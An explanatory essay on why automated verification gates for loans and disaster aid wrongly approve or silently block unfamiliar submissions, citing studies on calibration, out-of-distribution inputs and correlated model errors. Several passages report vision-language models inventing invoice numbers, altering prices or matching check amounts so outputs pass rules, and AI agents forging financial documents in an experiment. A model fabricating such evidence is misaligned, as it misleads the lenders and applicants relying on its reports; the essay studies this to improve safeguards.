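American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* (2026) names the only four banks that opened in the United States in 2025, among them BankMiami and Solutions Plus Bank of Albertville, Alabama. If a gate's training data ended in 2024, it would include no statements from these banks. A reviewer can still judge their statements in the usual way, because the banks' opening did not change what makes a statement good evidence. The gate has no grounds to block these statements, but it has no tested basis for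 approving them by appearance.

The trust deed causes trouble earlier, when the gate sorts documents by type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits the most popular benchmark for document classifiers. The benchmark's 16 categories include invoices, letters and resumes, but not trust deeds or bank statements. A classifier limited to those categories would have to assign the deed to one of them, perhaps forms, and a gate that relied on it might then search the deed for a balance. Larson and Leach treat this as a separate problem from recognizing a known type of document from a new source. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the model should make no prediction when the class is new. The application should still go ahead, because the applicant may well have money in the trust.

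The gift rules did change, twice in 2026. Freddie Mac, like Fannie Mae, buys mortgages from US lenders. Its *Guide Bulletin 2026-9* (2026), issued on July 1, let borrowers use gifts from a business owned by a related person if that person signs the gift letter and the letter states the ownership interest. It also limited the duty to trace large deposits to those made in the 60 days before the lender received the application. Both changes took effect immediately. The right decision on a statement showing $15,000 from the company of the applicant's mother could therefore have changed between June 30 and July 1.

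According to Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor September 2026 Release Notes* (2026), the messages in its underwriting system were due to reflect the new rules on September 13, 74 days after the bulletin. Fannie Mae's *Update to Selling Guide Announcement SEL-2026-01* (2026) records that it also revised its definition of acceptable donors, with immediate effect. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift* notes that with images, the right answers rarely change unless the inputs change too. Lending rules, however, can change while the statements look the same, so comparing new statements with old ones would not reveal the change.

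How to classify the blurred statement depends partly on the training data. If blurred scans were common there, the statement is a standard submission that is hard to read. If the owner has only just started accepting phone photographs, it is also an example of covariate shift, and Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images among the causes. Training on more blurred pages may help with mild blur, but it cannot recover a digit that is missing from the image. A second photograph might show the digit.

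The forgery can occur without any shift. If it is perfect, the gate receives the same x as it would from a genuine statement, so the best possible score is the share of such statements that are genuine. If that share is 999 in 1,000, a score of 0.999 is correct, even for the forgery. If editing tools then become cheap and one such statement in 50 is forged, the correct score falls to 0.98 even though the statements look the same as before, which is a concept shift. The gate should now refer them all, but it will keep giving 0.999.

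### Familiar does not mean true

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows in a small experiment that a familiar appearance is weak evidence that a document is genuine. AI agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers in 47 genuine financial documents, producing 134 forged files for three fictitious applicants, but left the layouts, amounts and dates unchanged. Three people with experience as underwriters or loan processors, who did not know about the edits, returned 132 judgments and marked 115 of the files "clear".

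A reviewer mentioned something that the edits had caused in only 14 judgments (10.6%), and each time it was a mismatch between identifiers, such as two different account numbers in one statement. Ren and colleagues had knowingly left these mismatches in. No reviewer cited real evidence of forgery for the 31 judged files where the researchers' checks found no mismatch.

Unfamiliar features can still be authentic. The reviewers also questioned background shading that appeared in the genuine statements too, a brokerage account that really had a zero balance, and tax-form amounts that seemed to be missing digits but were below one dollar.

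The experiment had three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, so it cannot give a general detection rate or a false-alarm rate. It also comes from a company that develops fraud-detection products. Still, a forger who used consistent identifiers would have removed every clue the reviewers correctly cited. Ren and colleagues recommend using evidence from outside the document, such as records confirmed by the issuer.

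Unfamiliarity might still be informative. For example, forgers may prefer banks that reviewers have never heard of. An owner can learn whether this is so only by checking such cases and recording the results, and a new kind of submission has no results yet.

### Two errors from one rule

The cost rule from the previous section approves claims scored 0.99 or above and blocks those scored 0.05 or below. The score for an unfamiliar submission may be far too high or far too low.

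Suppose a gate gives a claim a score of 0.995, but claims like it are true only 60% of the time. The expected cost of approval appears to be $2,000 × 0.005 = $10, which is less than the $20 cost of a review, so the gate approves the claim. The actual expected cost is $2,000 × 0.4 = $800.

Now suppose another claim scores 0.03, although claims like it are true 90% of the time. The gate calculates the expected cost of blocking it as $400 × 0.03 = $12, so it blocks the claim. The actual expected cost is $400 × 0.9 = $360. A review would have cost $20, and with the right probabilities the rule would have chosen review in both cases.

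The same rule has wrongly approved one claim and wrongly blocked another, though its arithmetic was correct both times. The approval could go through without real scrutiny, and the block could happen without anyone being told. Raising the approval threshold to 0.997 would catch the first claim, but it would also send every standard claim between 0.99 and 0.997 to a reviewer.

A calibration check may not reveal the problem, even if it includes some of these claims. For example, suppose 10,000 claims all score 0.995, of which 9,900 are of a standard kind that is true 99.9% of the time and 100 are of a rare kind that is true 60% of the time. Together they are true about 99.5% of the time, so the score is well calibrated. Approving them all costs an average of about $10 each, as the score implies, but the 100 rare claims account for $80,000 of the $99,800 in expected losses.

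### When the model has read the web

The training distribution is well defined for a model trained on a bank's own invoices. But many gates now use general vision-language models, trained on large amounts of web data that their developers rarely disclose in full. Nobody outside the developer can confirm whether that data included trust deeds or passbooks, though it probably included many. If so, it is unclear what would count as outside the model's training distribution.

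Researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an input lies outside a model's training distribution. For a clean test, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a small model trained from scratch on stories by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and then inserted errors. In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025), Jungo and Fischer fine-tuned (further trained) a general model on 1,600 old scans from tobacco litigation. They then tested it on more scans from that archive and on modern documents, which they labeled out-of-distribution. The model classified 94% to 96% of the modern documents correctly, depending on the training method, but only 78% to 86% of the scans. Jungo and Fischer note that the modern documents may have been in the model's original training data. Errors in the answer key could also have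 lowered its score on the scans, since Larson and Leach found that about 10.5% of the archive's labels are wrong.

In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree that a single training distribution is too coarse for these models. They define a separate distribution for each stage of training and call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlikely under any stage that matters for the task. For example, an instruction in an unusual format may be ordinary in the web data but unlike anything in the data later used to train the model to follow instructions.

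The same reasoning applies to calibration, though it is not a stage in their scheme. The threshold came from the calibration set, which the gate's owner has even if the model's developer discloses nothing. A general model may read BankMiami's statements perfectly, but if the calibration set contains neither those statements nor similar ones, the owner has not tested whether a score of 0.995 on them means a 99.5% chance of being correct.

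The objection is still partly right, because a calibration set has no marked boundary. The owner has to decide which similarities count, such as issuer, document type or upload method. A statement from a new bank may have an ordinary layout even though the issuer is unfamiliar. Once the owner has chosen, it is easy to count the matching examples. The test in the previous section required at least 230 readings without a mistake to certify an error rate of 1%, so a dozen passbooks are too few to certify that rate for passbooks. The owner should also record the date of the answers, because any from before July 1, 2026 reflect Freddie Mac's old gift rules, even if the statements closely match those arriving today.

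## Why a gate approves submissions it has no basis to judge

A gate that cannot test a submission should refer it, but it may approve it instead because some step between the submission and the decision turns missing knowledge into an ordinary-looking number. At least six kinds of step can do this, some inside the models and others in a few lines of code that nobody considered risky.

### A fixed list of document types

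Suppose an applicant uploads a trust deed to a gate whose classifier can label a document only as a bank statement, pay stub or tax form. The classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax formula then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the three results.

Because of that division, the three probabilities always add up to 1, with no probability assigned to "none of these". If the deed's logits are 2, 1 and 0, the top type gets a probability of 0.67. If the logits are five times as large (10, 5 and 0), it gets 0.99.

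Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common kind of network drifts toward the second case. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The argument runs as follows:

1. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
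2. Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a growing factor. Beyond some point, the result stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to the factor.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the top probability approaches 1.

The theorem has two conditions. The first is that no two classes have logits that change with the input in exactly the same way in that last region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. The second is that the inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to a scanned page. It applies to a ReLU network whose inputs are numbers such as account balances or floor areas, unless the owner caps them. The theorem does not specify how large an input must be before confidence becomes high.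 Confidence might reach 0.99 at twice the largest training value or at a thousand times that value.

Dividing all the logits by a constant does not solve the problem. With a constant of 5, the 0.99 above falls to 0.67, but logits of 50, 25 and 0 bring it back to 0.99. A stricter approval threshold fails for the same reason. Hein and colleagues had more success when they filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and trained the network on that variant. Confidence fell on noise and on unrelated images, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

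Many newer classifiers are built on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The owner writes a phrase for each type, such as "a photo of a bank statement", and softmax converts the similarities into probabilities. Each similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the logits are bounded, but CLIP multiplies the similarities by a scale factor before softmax is applied. If that factor is 100, a lead of 0.05 over the only other type gives a probability of 0.99. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) reports that such scores can still be overconfident on unknown classes. Later remedies include training on examples of outsiders and adding "none of the above" phrases, but Tamang and colleagues warn that these depend heavily on which examples and phrases the designer picks.

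Assigning the wrong document type also affects later steps. *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a system that chooses its extraction prompt by document type, so a misclassified document gets the wrong prompt, which leads to systematic errors in the extracted fields.

A test with few possible answers can also overstate a model's ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) evaluated models that read bank checks. Every generative model with at least 2 billion parameters scored 0.988 or higher out of 1 on the bank's name. The checks came from only three banks (Chase, Citi and Bank of America), and the study attributes the high scores to models having in effect memorized those names. A check from a different bank, such as BankMiami, would show whether a model reads the name or picks one of the three.

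The simplest protection is to require evidence that a document belongs to a given type before accepting it as that type. For example, the gate might treat a page as a bank statement only if it finds an account holder, a statement period and a closing balance. An "other" category also helps, but mostly with the kinds of document covered by its training examples. A separate novelty check can be added too, though it has its own problems.

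### Trees beyond the edge of their data

A decision tree estimates a home's price by applying yes-or-no tests, such as whether the floor area exceeds 250 square meters. It returns the average price of the training homes with the same results. Every cut-off lies between values in the training data. If the largest training home has 300 square meters, no floor-area test can separate it from a home of 600, and the tree gives both the average price for its group of largest homes, say $800,000. It would return the same figure for an entry of 6,000 square meters, which is probably a typing error.

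Each tree in a boosted model such as LightGBM is flat beyond the data, so the sum of the trees is flat too.

For the 600-square-meter home, the estimate is probably too low, which hurts the owner. False approvals come from features that lower the price, such as distance from a city. Suppose the training homes were all within 40 kilometers of a city, and prices fell from $500,000 at the center to $300,000 at 40 kilometers. A similar house 150 kilometers out is worth $120,000, but the trees still estimate $300,000, so a gate that compares the claim with this estimate approves a claim of $290,000. The estimate would be the same at 400 kilometers, because the trees don't account for any distance beyond the training range.

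A straight line fitted to the same prices would value the house at minus $250,000. That estimate is worse than the trees', but any check on the output would stop it. The trees' estimate is an ordinary price for the area, so the same check could let it through.

Flat extrapolation does less harm when the training data already include the extreme. In OCBC's gate, for example, the count of similar documents cannot fall below zero, and Jin and colleagues found that low counts lower the score, as they should.

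An owner can store the smallest and largest training value of each input and refer any submission with a value outside that range. This check takes little effort and would catch both houses above. It would miss a home of 290 square meters with one bedroom, because each value is within range and only the combination is new. Counting the training homes that follow the same path through the tree catches some of these unfamiliar combinations.

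### Rules with nothing to check

An international bank account number (IBAN) includes two check digits. To test an IBAN, software moves the first four characters to the end, converts the letters to numbers and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1.

American banks do not issue IBANs, so a test that checks whether every IBAN on a statement is valid has nothing to check on an American one. The sentence "every IBAN on this page is valid" is true of a page that has none, and most programming languages likewise return true when a program tests every item in an empty list. A gate that approves when no rule fails will therefore count the test as passed.

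The table shows a hypothetical gate with ten such rules.

| Submission | Rules that apply | Passed | Failed | If the gate requires no failures | If it also requires eight passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard statement | 10 | 10 | 0 | Approve | Approve |
| Clumsy forgery of it | 10 | 7 | 3 | Refer | Refer |
| Photographed passbook | 2 | 2 | 0 | Approve | Refer |

A gate that approves a submission unless a rule fails favors unfamiliar submissions. The less a submission resembles the documents the rule writers had in mind, the fewer rules apply to it, so fewer can fail. Requiring every rule to run fixes this but refers more submissions for manual review. A better design would name the most important rules and require only those to run. Fannie Mae's validation service has a third result, "unable to validate", for submissions it can't check, separate from those that pass or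 fail.

A learned score that combines several rules can ignore a rule whose result never varied in the training data. The documents in OCBC's tests had no numbers with checksums, so the checksum result would have been the same for every training example, and a decision tree cannot split on a constant value. If a model trained only on those documents later received a statement with an invalid IBAN, the failed checksum would not lower the statement's score.

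### Blanks filled with typical values

A valuation model that expects 40 inputs may not run with 37, so software often fills in the missing ones, commonly with the median or the most frequent value. Suppose homes in a district sell for $400,000 in average condition and $250,000 in poor condition. If an owner leaves the condition blank, the software enters "average" and the model returns $400,000, even if the home is in poor condition.

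People have a reason to leave out bad news, so homes with a blank may be in worse condition than most. If half of them are in poor condition and half in average condition, the correct estimate for a home with a blank is $325,000. Filling a dozen blanks with the median also puts a home closer to the middle of the training data than most real homes are, so a novelty check that runs after the filling could miss it.

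Vision-language models do something similar with symbols. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, tested models on receipts and found that they often read an ambiguous "$" as US dollars, even when the seller's address pointed to Canada or Australia. Gemini-3-Pro made 241 errors in the currency field. If our applicant's $60,000 were in Canadian dollars, it would be worth US$42,000 at an exchange rate of 70 US cents, and a gate that assumed US dollars would approve her even though she needs US$48,000.

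Zero is a particularly bad value to fill in for missing data. Wang and colleagues scored a zero and an empty field as the same answer, which is reasonable for comparing models whose output formats vary. In a lender's gate, the same convention would treat a loan balance the model failed to read as a debt of zero.

*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes whether a field has a value, is explicitly empty, or is absent from the model's output. It counts a value as a hallucination if the source has none, and a missing value as an omission if the source has one. A gate can use the same labels in its decision, widen the range of its estimate when an input is missing, and refer the submission when the missing input is the one under test. A model can also learn from the labels what a blank has usually meant, but that meaning may not apply to a passbook,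 where the field is missing because the page has no box for it.

### Values that are not on the page

A paper check states its amount twice, in numerals and in words, and a mismatch is a warning of fraud or error. In *CARLAR Influence*, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), researchers at the bank BNY, tested whether vision-language models preserve that warning. They selected 243 checks with differing recorded amounts from a public collection. The records contained both amounts for 124 of these checks and only one for the other 119, where the researchers coded the blank amount as zero.

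In one condition, the researchers covered the numerals on each check with a black box and asked the models for the numeric amount anyway, then asked for the amount in words from the full image. GPT-4.1 returned matching amounts for 73.7% of the checks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for 49.0%. Matching answers on such a check cannot both be right, yet the models' stated confidence could stay high. In the worst group of matching answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.93. A gate that compared the two amounts would find no discrepancy, and stated confidence, which was also a weak signal in OCBC's tests, would often fail to reveal the problem.

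Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not prove that the model copied one amount from the other. The blank records also make the 73.7% hard to interpret, and both models date from 2025. The attempted remedy, adding a picture of a table of worked examples, raised the share of checks on which Claude got both amounts right by up to 11.5 percentage points, but the gain on the 124 clear mismatches was smaller and not statistically significant. For GPT-4.1, verified examples increased the share of matching answers.

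The receipts study found models inventing evidence that satisfies a gate's rules. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini-3-Pro often made up a plausible one. When the line items did not add up to the total, models sometimes changed a price or added a tax that was not on the receipt. The receipt would then pass a rule that items must sum to the total, because the rule would check the model's output rather than the receipt itself.

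Wang and colleagues compared Gemini-3-Pro with a small Qwen model they had trained on receipts. Gemini invented 516 values and Qwen 248, but Qwen left out 849 values it should have reported. A gate will usually refer a submission with a missing value, but it may approve one with an invented value.

The training rewarded Qwen for leaving a field blank when the receipt had no value for it. A correct blank earned 0.3, an invented value −0.5, an omission 0 and a correct value up to 1. This training cut invented values by as much as 68.9% in complex fields, but the scoring was still lenient toward guesses. Suppose the model would read the value correctly if it is there, and let q be the probability that it is there. Writing a value earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and leaving a blank earns 0.3(1 − q). Writing a value has the higher expected reward once q exceeds 0.44, whereas the costs in the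 earlier example required a probability of 0.99 for approval.

In these failures, models fill a gap in the evidence, but they can also override evidence that is legible. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 systems transcribed clean pages of web text in which about 5% of the characters were wrong, for example because the inner letters of some words were scrambled. Restoring the normal spelling accounted for between zero and 58.6% of each system's errors on scrambled English words, with zero for the two traditional OCR programs and Gemini-3-Flash.

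In a closer test of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the researchers highlighted a single scrambled word and asked for it. The model restored the normal spelling of 8% to 10% of words with four to six letters, and of none with eight or more. Corrections of this kind would matter in an ownership check. If a careless forger types "Smtih" and the model returns "Smith", the name matches the application and the clue is gone. (Lee and colleagues scrambled ordinary text, so the rate for names could differ, and they did not test account numbers.)

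When evidence is missing, the best response is often not to answer. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured how often vision-language models hold back in this way. They wrote questions about photographs, made half of the questions impossible to answer from the photograph, and filtered out those whose wording gave this away. The table shows the average results on 300 test questions.

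| Models | How the researchers asked | Unanswerable questions recognized | Answerable questions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight open models | The question alone | 11.4% | 100.0% |
| Eight open models | "Is this answerable?" | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models | The question alone | 16.3% | 98.0% |
| Three closed models | "Is this answerable?" | 94.9% | 68.4% |

The models can often tell that evidence is missing, but they answer anyway unless someone asks about it. A gate could ask first, but if the closed models did as well on statements, they would wrongly refer 316 of every 1,000 readable ones.

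He and Chen also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether to answer a question before answering it. Its share of correct decisions on their own test rose from 57% to 86%. On a different benchmark with other kinds of images, its score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.57, so the model's ability to recognize missing evidence was largely limited to familiar cases.

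*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reported a similar result with current models, which answered nearly all unanswerable questions under ordinary prompts. Models abstained much more readily when a page was missing than when the evidence was there but degraded. A gate is therefore more likely to refer a bank statement without its third page than one with a smudged balance, although both lack the same number.

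Another protection is to check each of the model's values against the page. OCBC's gate searches for each value in a traditional OCR transcript. The transcription results above suggest why this helps, since OCR programs did not restore a single scrambled word. The search can catch an invented invoice number or an altered price, but not a real value taken from the wrong part of the page. It is also less useful for handwriting, which OCR reads poorly.

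### Two models with the same blind spot

A second model is an attractive safeguard because it seems to multiply small risks. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both accept only 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. With error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, and correlation ρ between the errors,

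share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 10%, a correlation of 0.25 raises the result from 1% to 3.25%. A correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, so the second model adds nothing.

The 0.25 is realistic, since it is the average Gorbett and colleagues measured in the text answers of 15 open models judging the same true and false statements. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements. Choosing models from different developers helped little. In tests that read each model's judgment from its internal activity, one method gave a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

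Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree on some of the items, so part of the shortfall may reflect a debatable answer key.

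Models often make the same mistakes even on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The correlation between pairs can also understate how often all members of a panel are wrong together. If three readers are each wrong half the time and every pair is independent, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never, depending on how their errors line up. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap among 67 models. All of them missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

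None of these experiments involved extracting data from documents. OCBC's tests did, but on invoices and advertising order forms rather than evidence of assets. Combining the two vision-language models changed the AUROC of the fused score by less than 0.01 in each comparison, usually for the better. Being able to choose between the models' readings was also useful in itself.

An owner who doesn't know the right answers can still find some shared errors by giving each model two opposite claims, such as "the balance is at least $48,000" and "the balance is below $48,000". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In the text answers that Gorbett and colleagues studied, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. The test misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

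Adding a different source of evidence is better than adding another reviewer of the same document. If a forged bank statement shows $60,000, two models that read it perfectly will both report $60,000, and a person who approves too readily may accept that figure too. The bank's own records would show a different amount.

### What stronger models would fix

Models keep improving, and fewer documents should be unfamiliar to a model trained on more kinds of them. If so, an owner could mostly wait for better models. The transcription experiment gives this idea some support. When Lee and colleagues altered the text, errors in English rose by up to 1.65 percentage points with Gemini-2.5-Flash, but by no more than 0.23 points with its successor, Gemini-3-Flash, which needed no special training for the task.

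A better model reduces wrong approvals even if some submissions are still unfamiliar to it. Suppose a gate receives 100,000 submissions a year, its model has no basis to judge 5% of them, and it wrongly approves 30% of those. A model with no basis to judge only 1% would reduce these wrong approvals from 1,500 to 300 at the same 30% rate.

The remaining 300 could be just as hard to find. Gemini-3-Flash did less well in Korean, where altered text added 1.3 to 2.1 points of error. Ordinary tests do not reveal such weaknesses either. On clean English pages, Gemini-3-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35% of words wrong, so an owner who compared them on standard submissions would have seen no difference. With scrambled words on the page, the error rate on the untouched words rose to 1.2 times that level for Gemini and 6.3 times for Qwen.

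More accurate models may also be worse at checking each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate pair can still accept fewer false claims overall because both models make fewer errors, but requiring them to agree removes less of the remaining risk than their error rates suggest.

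Several of the failures in this section occur outside the language model, so a better model would not fix them. They include how a valuation tree treats a remote house, what the code does with an empty list of IBANs, and which condition rating the software enters for a blank field. These failures need ordinary engineering fixes, most of which take little work.

A better reader also can't supply facts that the submission lacks. The gate's owner still needs a letter from the donor to decide whether a deposit was a gift or a loan, and a reply from the bank to decide whether a flawless statement is genuine.

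## Why a gate blocks valid submissions and nobody notices

A gate can also block a submission that its model has no basis to assess. Suppose an owner employs no reviewers, so the gate can only approve or block, with a single threshold at 0.83. One applicant sends a clumsy forgery whose totals do not add up, and it scores 0.03. Another sends a photographed passbook. The training data held no passbooks, and nothing on the page counts for or against the claim, so it scores 0.50. The gate blocks both and logs both as "declined", although only the first score meant that the claim was probably false.

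Official letters can blur the same distinction. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays for some home repairs after disasters in the United States. *Disaster Assistance* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that "ineligible" was not always final and could mean that FEMA needed more information. An applicant with a missing document could therefore get the same word as one whose house had too little damage to qualify.

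### An empty search result

Many asset checks look up a claim in a database, such as a land register or a network of banks. If the search finds nothing, the asset may not exist, the database may not cover that kind of asset, or the search may have failed to match the claim to an existing record.

Whether the software matches a submission to the right record depends on how strictly it compares fields. The US Social Security Administration verifies outside data if the fields match its own records exactly or differ only within certain tolerances, according to its inspector general. Strict tolerances prevent matches to the wrong person but miss more of the right ones, especially where names or addresses follow different conventions. In Puerto Rico, which has no standard address system, FEMA needlessly rejected homeowners whose property had more than one address or an inexact one, according to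 the National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group.

An empty result is stronger evidence against a claim when the database is more complete. Suppose 1,000 people claim to own their homes and 950 of them do. If the land register lists 80% of the true owners and none of the false claimants, 760 people match. The other 240 are 190 owners and 50 false claimants, so 79% of the people without a match are telling the truth. If the register listed 99% of owners, only about 10 of some 60 unmatched people would be owners, and a failed match would be strong evidence against the claim. A register can be 99% complete for suburban houses and far less complete for inherited farms, so the same empty result can deserve different treatment depending on the property.

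Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, shows that how to interpret an empty result is a policy choice. Most older and disabled applicants must have assets below a limit, and states check their accounts through electronic asset verification systems. Congress set a 2013 deadline for these systems, but more than a dozen states were still behind in 2018, according to MACPAC's *State Compliance with Electronic Asset Verification Requirements* (2020). The main vendor cannot get results from every institution, according to *Using Asset Verification Systems to Streamline Medicaid Determinations*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank. This matters most in rural areas that rely on local credit unions. Some banks reply by fax, and a reply can take two weeks.

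A Medicaid applicant claims to have little money, so an asset search that finds nothing is consistent with her claim. If she reports $1,000, the limit is $2,000, and the search finds no account, CBPP advises the state to treat her as eligible without asking for documents. Earlier federal guidance on renewals had states obtain a signed form whenever the search found nothing. An enrollee who did not return the form could lose her coverage even though there was no evidence that she had too much money. CBPP's approach also has a drawback, because it would approve someone with $30,000 in a credit union that the search does not reach.

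### True values that break a rule

Validators are rules that reject values their writers considered impossible or suspicious. Suppose a gate's owner looks at the floor areas of past homes and rejects any claim below the 1st percentile or above the 99th. If the past homes were genuine, the rule would have wrongly rejected 2% of them, and it will keep rejecting homes that are unusually small or large. This check does little harm if it refers those homes to a person, but it blocks valid claims if it's programmed to refuse them automatically.

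To avoid paying twice for the same damage, FEMA looks for applications that share an address. *Deemed Ineligible* (García, 2021) gives examples of how this can go wrong. FEMA denied many homeowners at a mobile home park in Texas because they shared a lot address. It also denied a mother of two in Houston because someone else in her apartment complex had applied from the same address. The addresses were correct in both cases. The rule works where each address belongs to one household, and FEMA makes exceptions for remote areas, where applicants can give satellite coordinates instead.

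When a submission must pass every rule, false rejections accumulate across rules as reading errors do across fields. If ten rules each wrongly reject 1% of valid standard submissions, independently of one another, the gate stops about 10% of them. If each rule wrongly rejects 10% of valid submissions of an unfamiliar kind, the gate stops about 65%. The passbook was too easy to approve because rules could not run on it, but rules that do run on a kind of submission they weren't written for make it too hard to approve.

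### Text lost on a new layout

A gate may also lose the evidence before any rule runs. In *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding*, El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues at ETH Zurich and IBM Research (2026) studied this problem with a small vision-language model that converts pages into structured text. They explain that such a model must locate a region of the page and identify its type, such as a table or a caption, before it can write out the contents. If it misses a region, everything inside can disappear from the output.

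The researchers added a separate detector that finds the regions first. The model's prompt includes the detector's list of region types and coordinates along with the full-page image, and the researchers trained the model further to use this list. They compared the original model with the new version on a familiar collection and on more than 10,000 pages with structures absent from the training data. In the table, precision is the share of the model's output that matches the correct text, recall is the share of the correct text that the model captured, and F1 combines the two.

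| Pages | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar layouts | Original | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Familiar layouts | With layout hints | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Unseen layouts | Original | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Unseen layouts | With layout hints | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On unseen layouts, the original model captured about a quarter of the text, but 94% of what it wrote was correct, so its errors were mostly omissions. The version with hints did better on these pages than on the familiar collection, so they were apparently not hard to read. An owner who tested only on familiar pages would have had little reason to prefer the version with hints.

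Some of the improvement may come from the extra training, because the comparison on unseen layouts does not separate its effect from that of the hints. The same team assembled the unseen pages, which are not public. The model has only 258 million parameters, and larger ones may lose less. Hints also don't solve every problem, since the score for tables on Chinese pages, which made up about 1% of the training data, rose from 0.01 to only 0.36 out of 1.

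Dropped text is safer than invented text for the gate's owner, but it can cause a valid claim to fail. Suppose a gate needs four fields from a bank statement. If each field had an independent 26% chance of surviving, all four would survive on only 0.5% of statements, compared with 66% at a 90% chance. Real losses are clustered, because missing a region loses every field in it. The gate would log "closing balance missing" and ask the applicant for a complete statement. She has already sent one, so she uploads the same file and gets the same result. If the gate then closes the application, it is a silent block, because the layout appears in neither the log nor the notice.

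A model can also get stuck repeating a passage until it reaches its output limit. El Hachem and colleagues found that, across 26,000 pages from seven industries, the original model did this on 3.9% of pages on average, and the version with hints on 2.4%. On English-language finance pages, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5%. A gate would probably record such a page as a timeout, and an engineer reading the log would look for a slow server.

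### Houses without deeds

The best-documented blocks in asset verification involve proof of home ownership. These blocks come from written rules and record searches rather than a trained model. FEMA has traditionally verified ownership through inspections and automated checks of public and government records (FEMA, 2022).

García reports that after Hurricane María struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, FEMA denied more than 77,000 households there because they could not prove that they owned their homes. FEMA's own rules did not require a property title, which about 20% of homes in Puerto Rico lack. Under Puerto Rican law, a household that occupies a property openly, peacefully and continuously for 30 years becomes its owner. The radio station KVPR (2018) reported on José López, who had acquired his house with a handshake 39 years earlier. If he had lived there openly the whole time, he owned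 it without a title. But six months after the storm, FEMA had not approved his application and was asking him to explain why he had no title.

FEMA wrote in its guidelines that a manual process could better handle unusual situations, such as those in places where families hand down property and few written records exist. But it did not refer many of the people who needed manual review to that process.

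Some of the 77,000 applicants who were refused may not have owned their homes, so not every refusal was an error. García's article draws on interviews with 10 survivors and 15 officials, lawyers and advocates, so it can explain how refusals happened but not what share were wrong. She also belonged to the coalition that pressed FEMA to change its policy. Appeals show that FEMA made a substantial number of errors of some kind. GAO found that 47,773 applicants in Puerto Rico appealed a decision about financial aid between 2016 and 2018, and 37.4% of them, about 17,900 people, won. These appeals covered every reason for denial, as well as disputes over the amount.

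Counting denials also misses some of the harm. García found that FEMA treated most homeowners without titles as renters, who can get help with their belongings but not with building repairs. Nationally, the average award was $4,184 for owners and $1,675 for renters. A homeowner paid as a renter would appear in the records as an approval.

These cases only partly fit the definition of a silent block because FEMA gave a reason, "ownership not verified". From that, applicants can tell which test they failed but not why. FEMA could give the same reason to a squatter with no right to the house and to a widow whose family has lived there since 1950.

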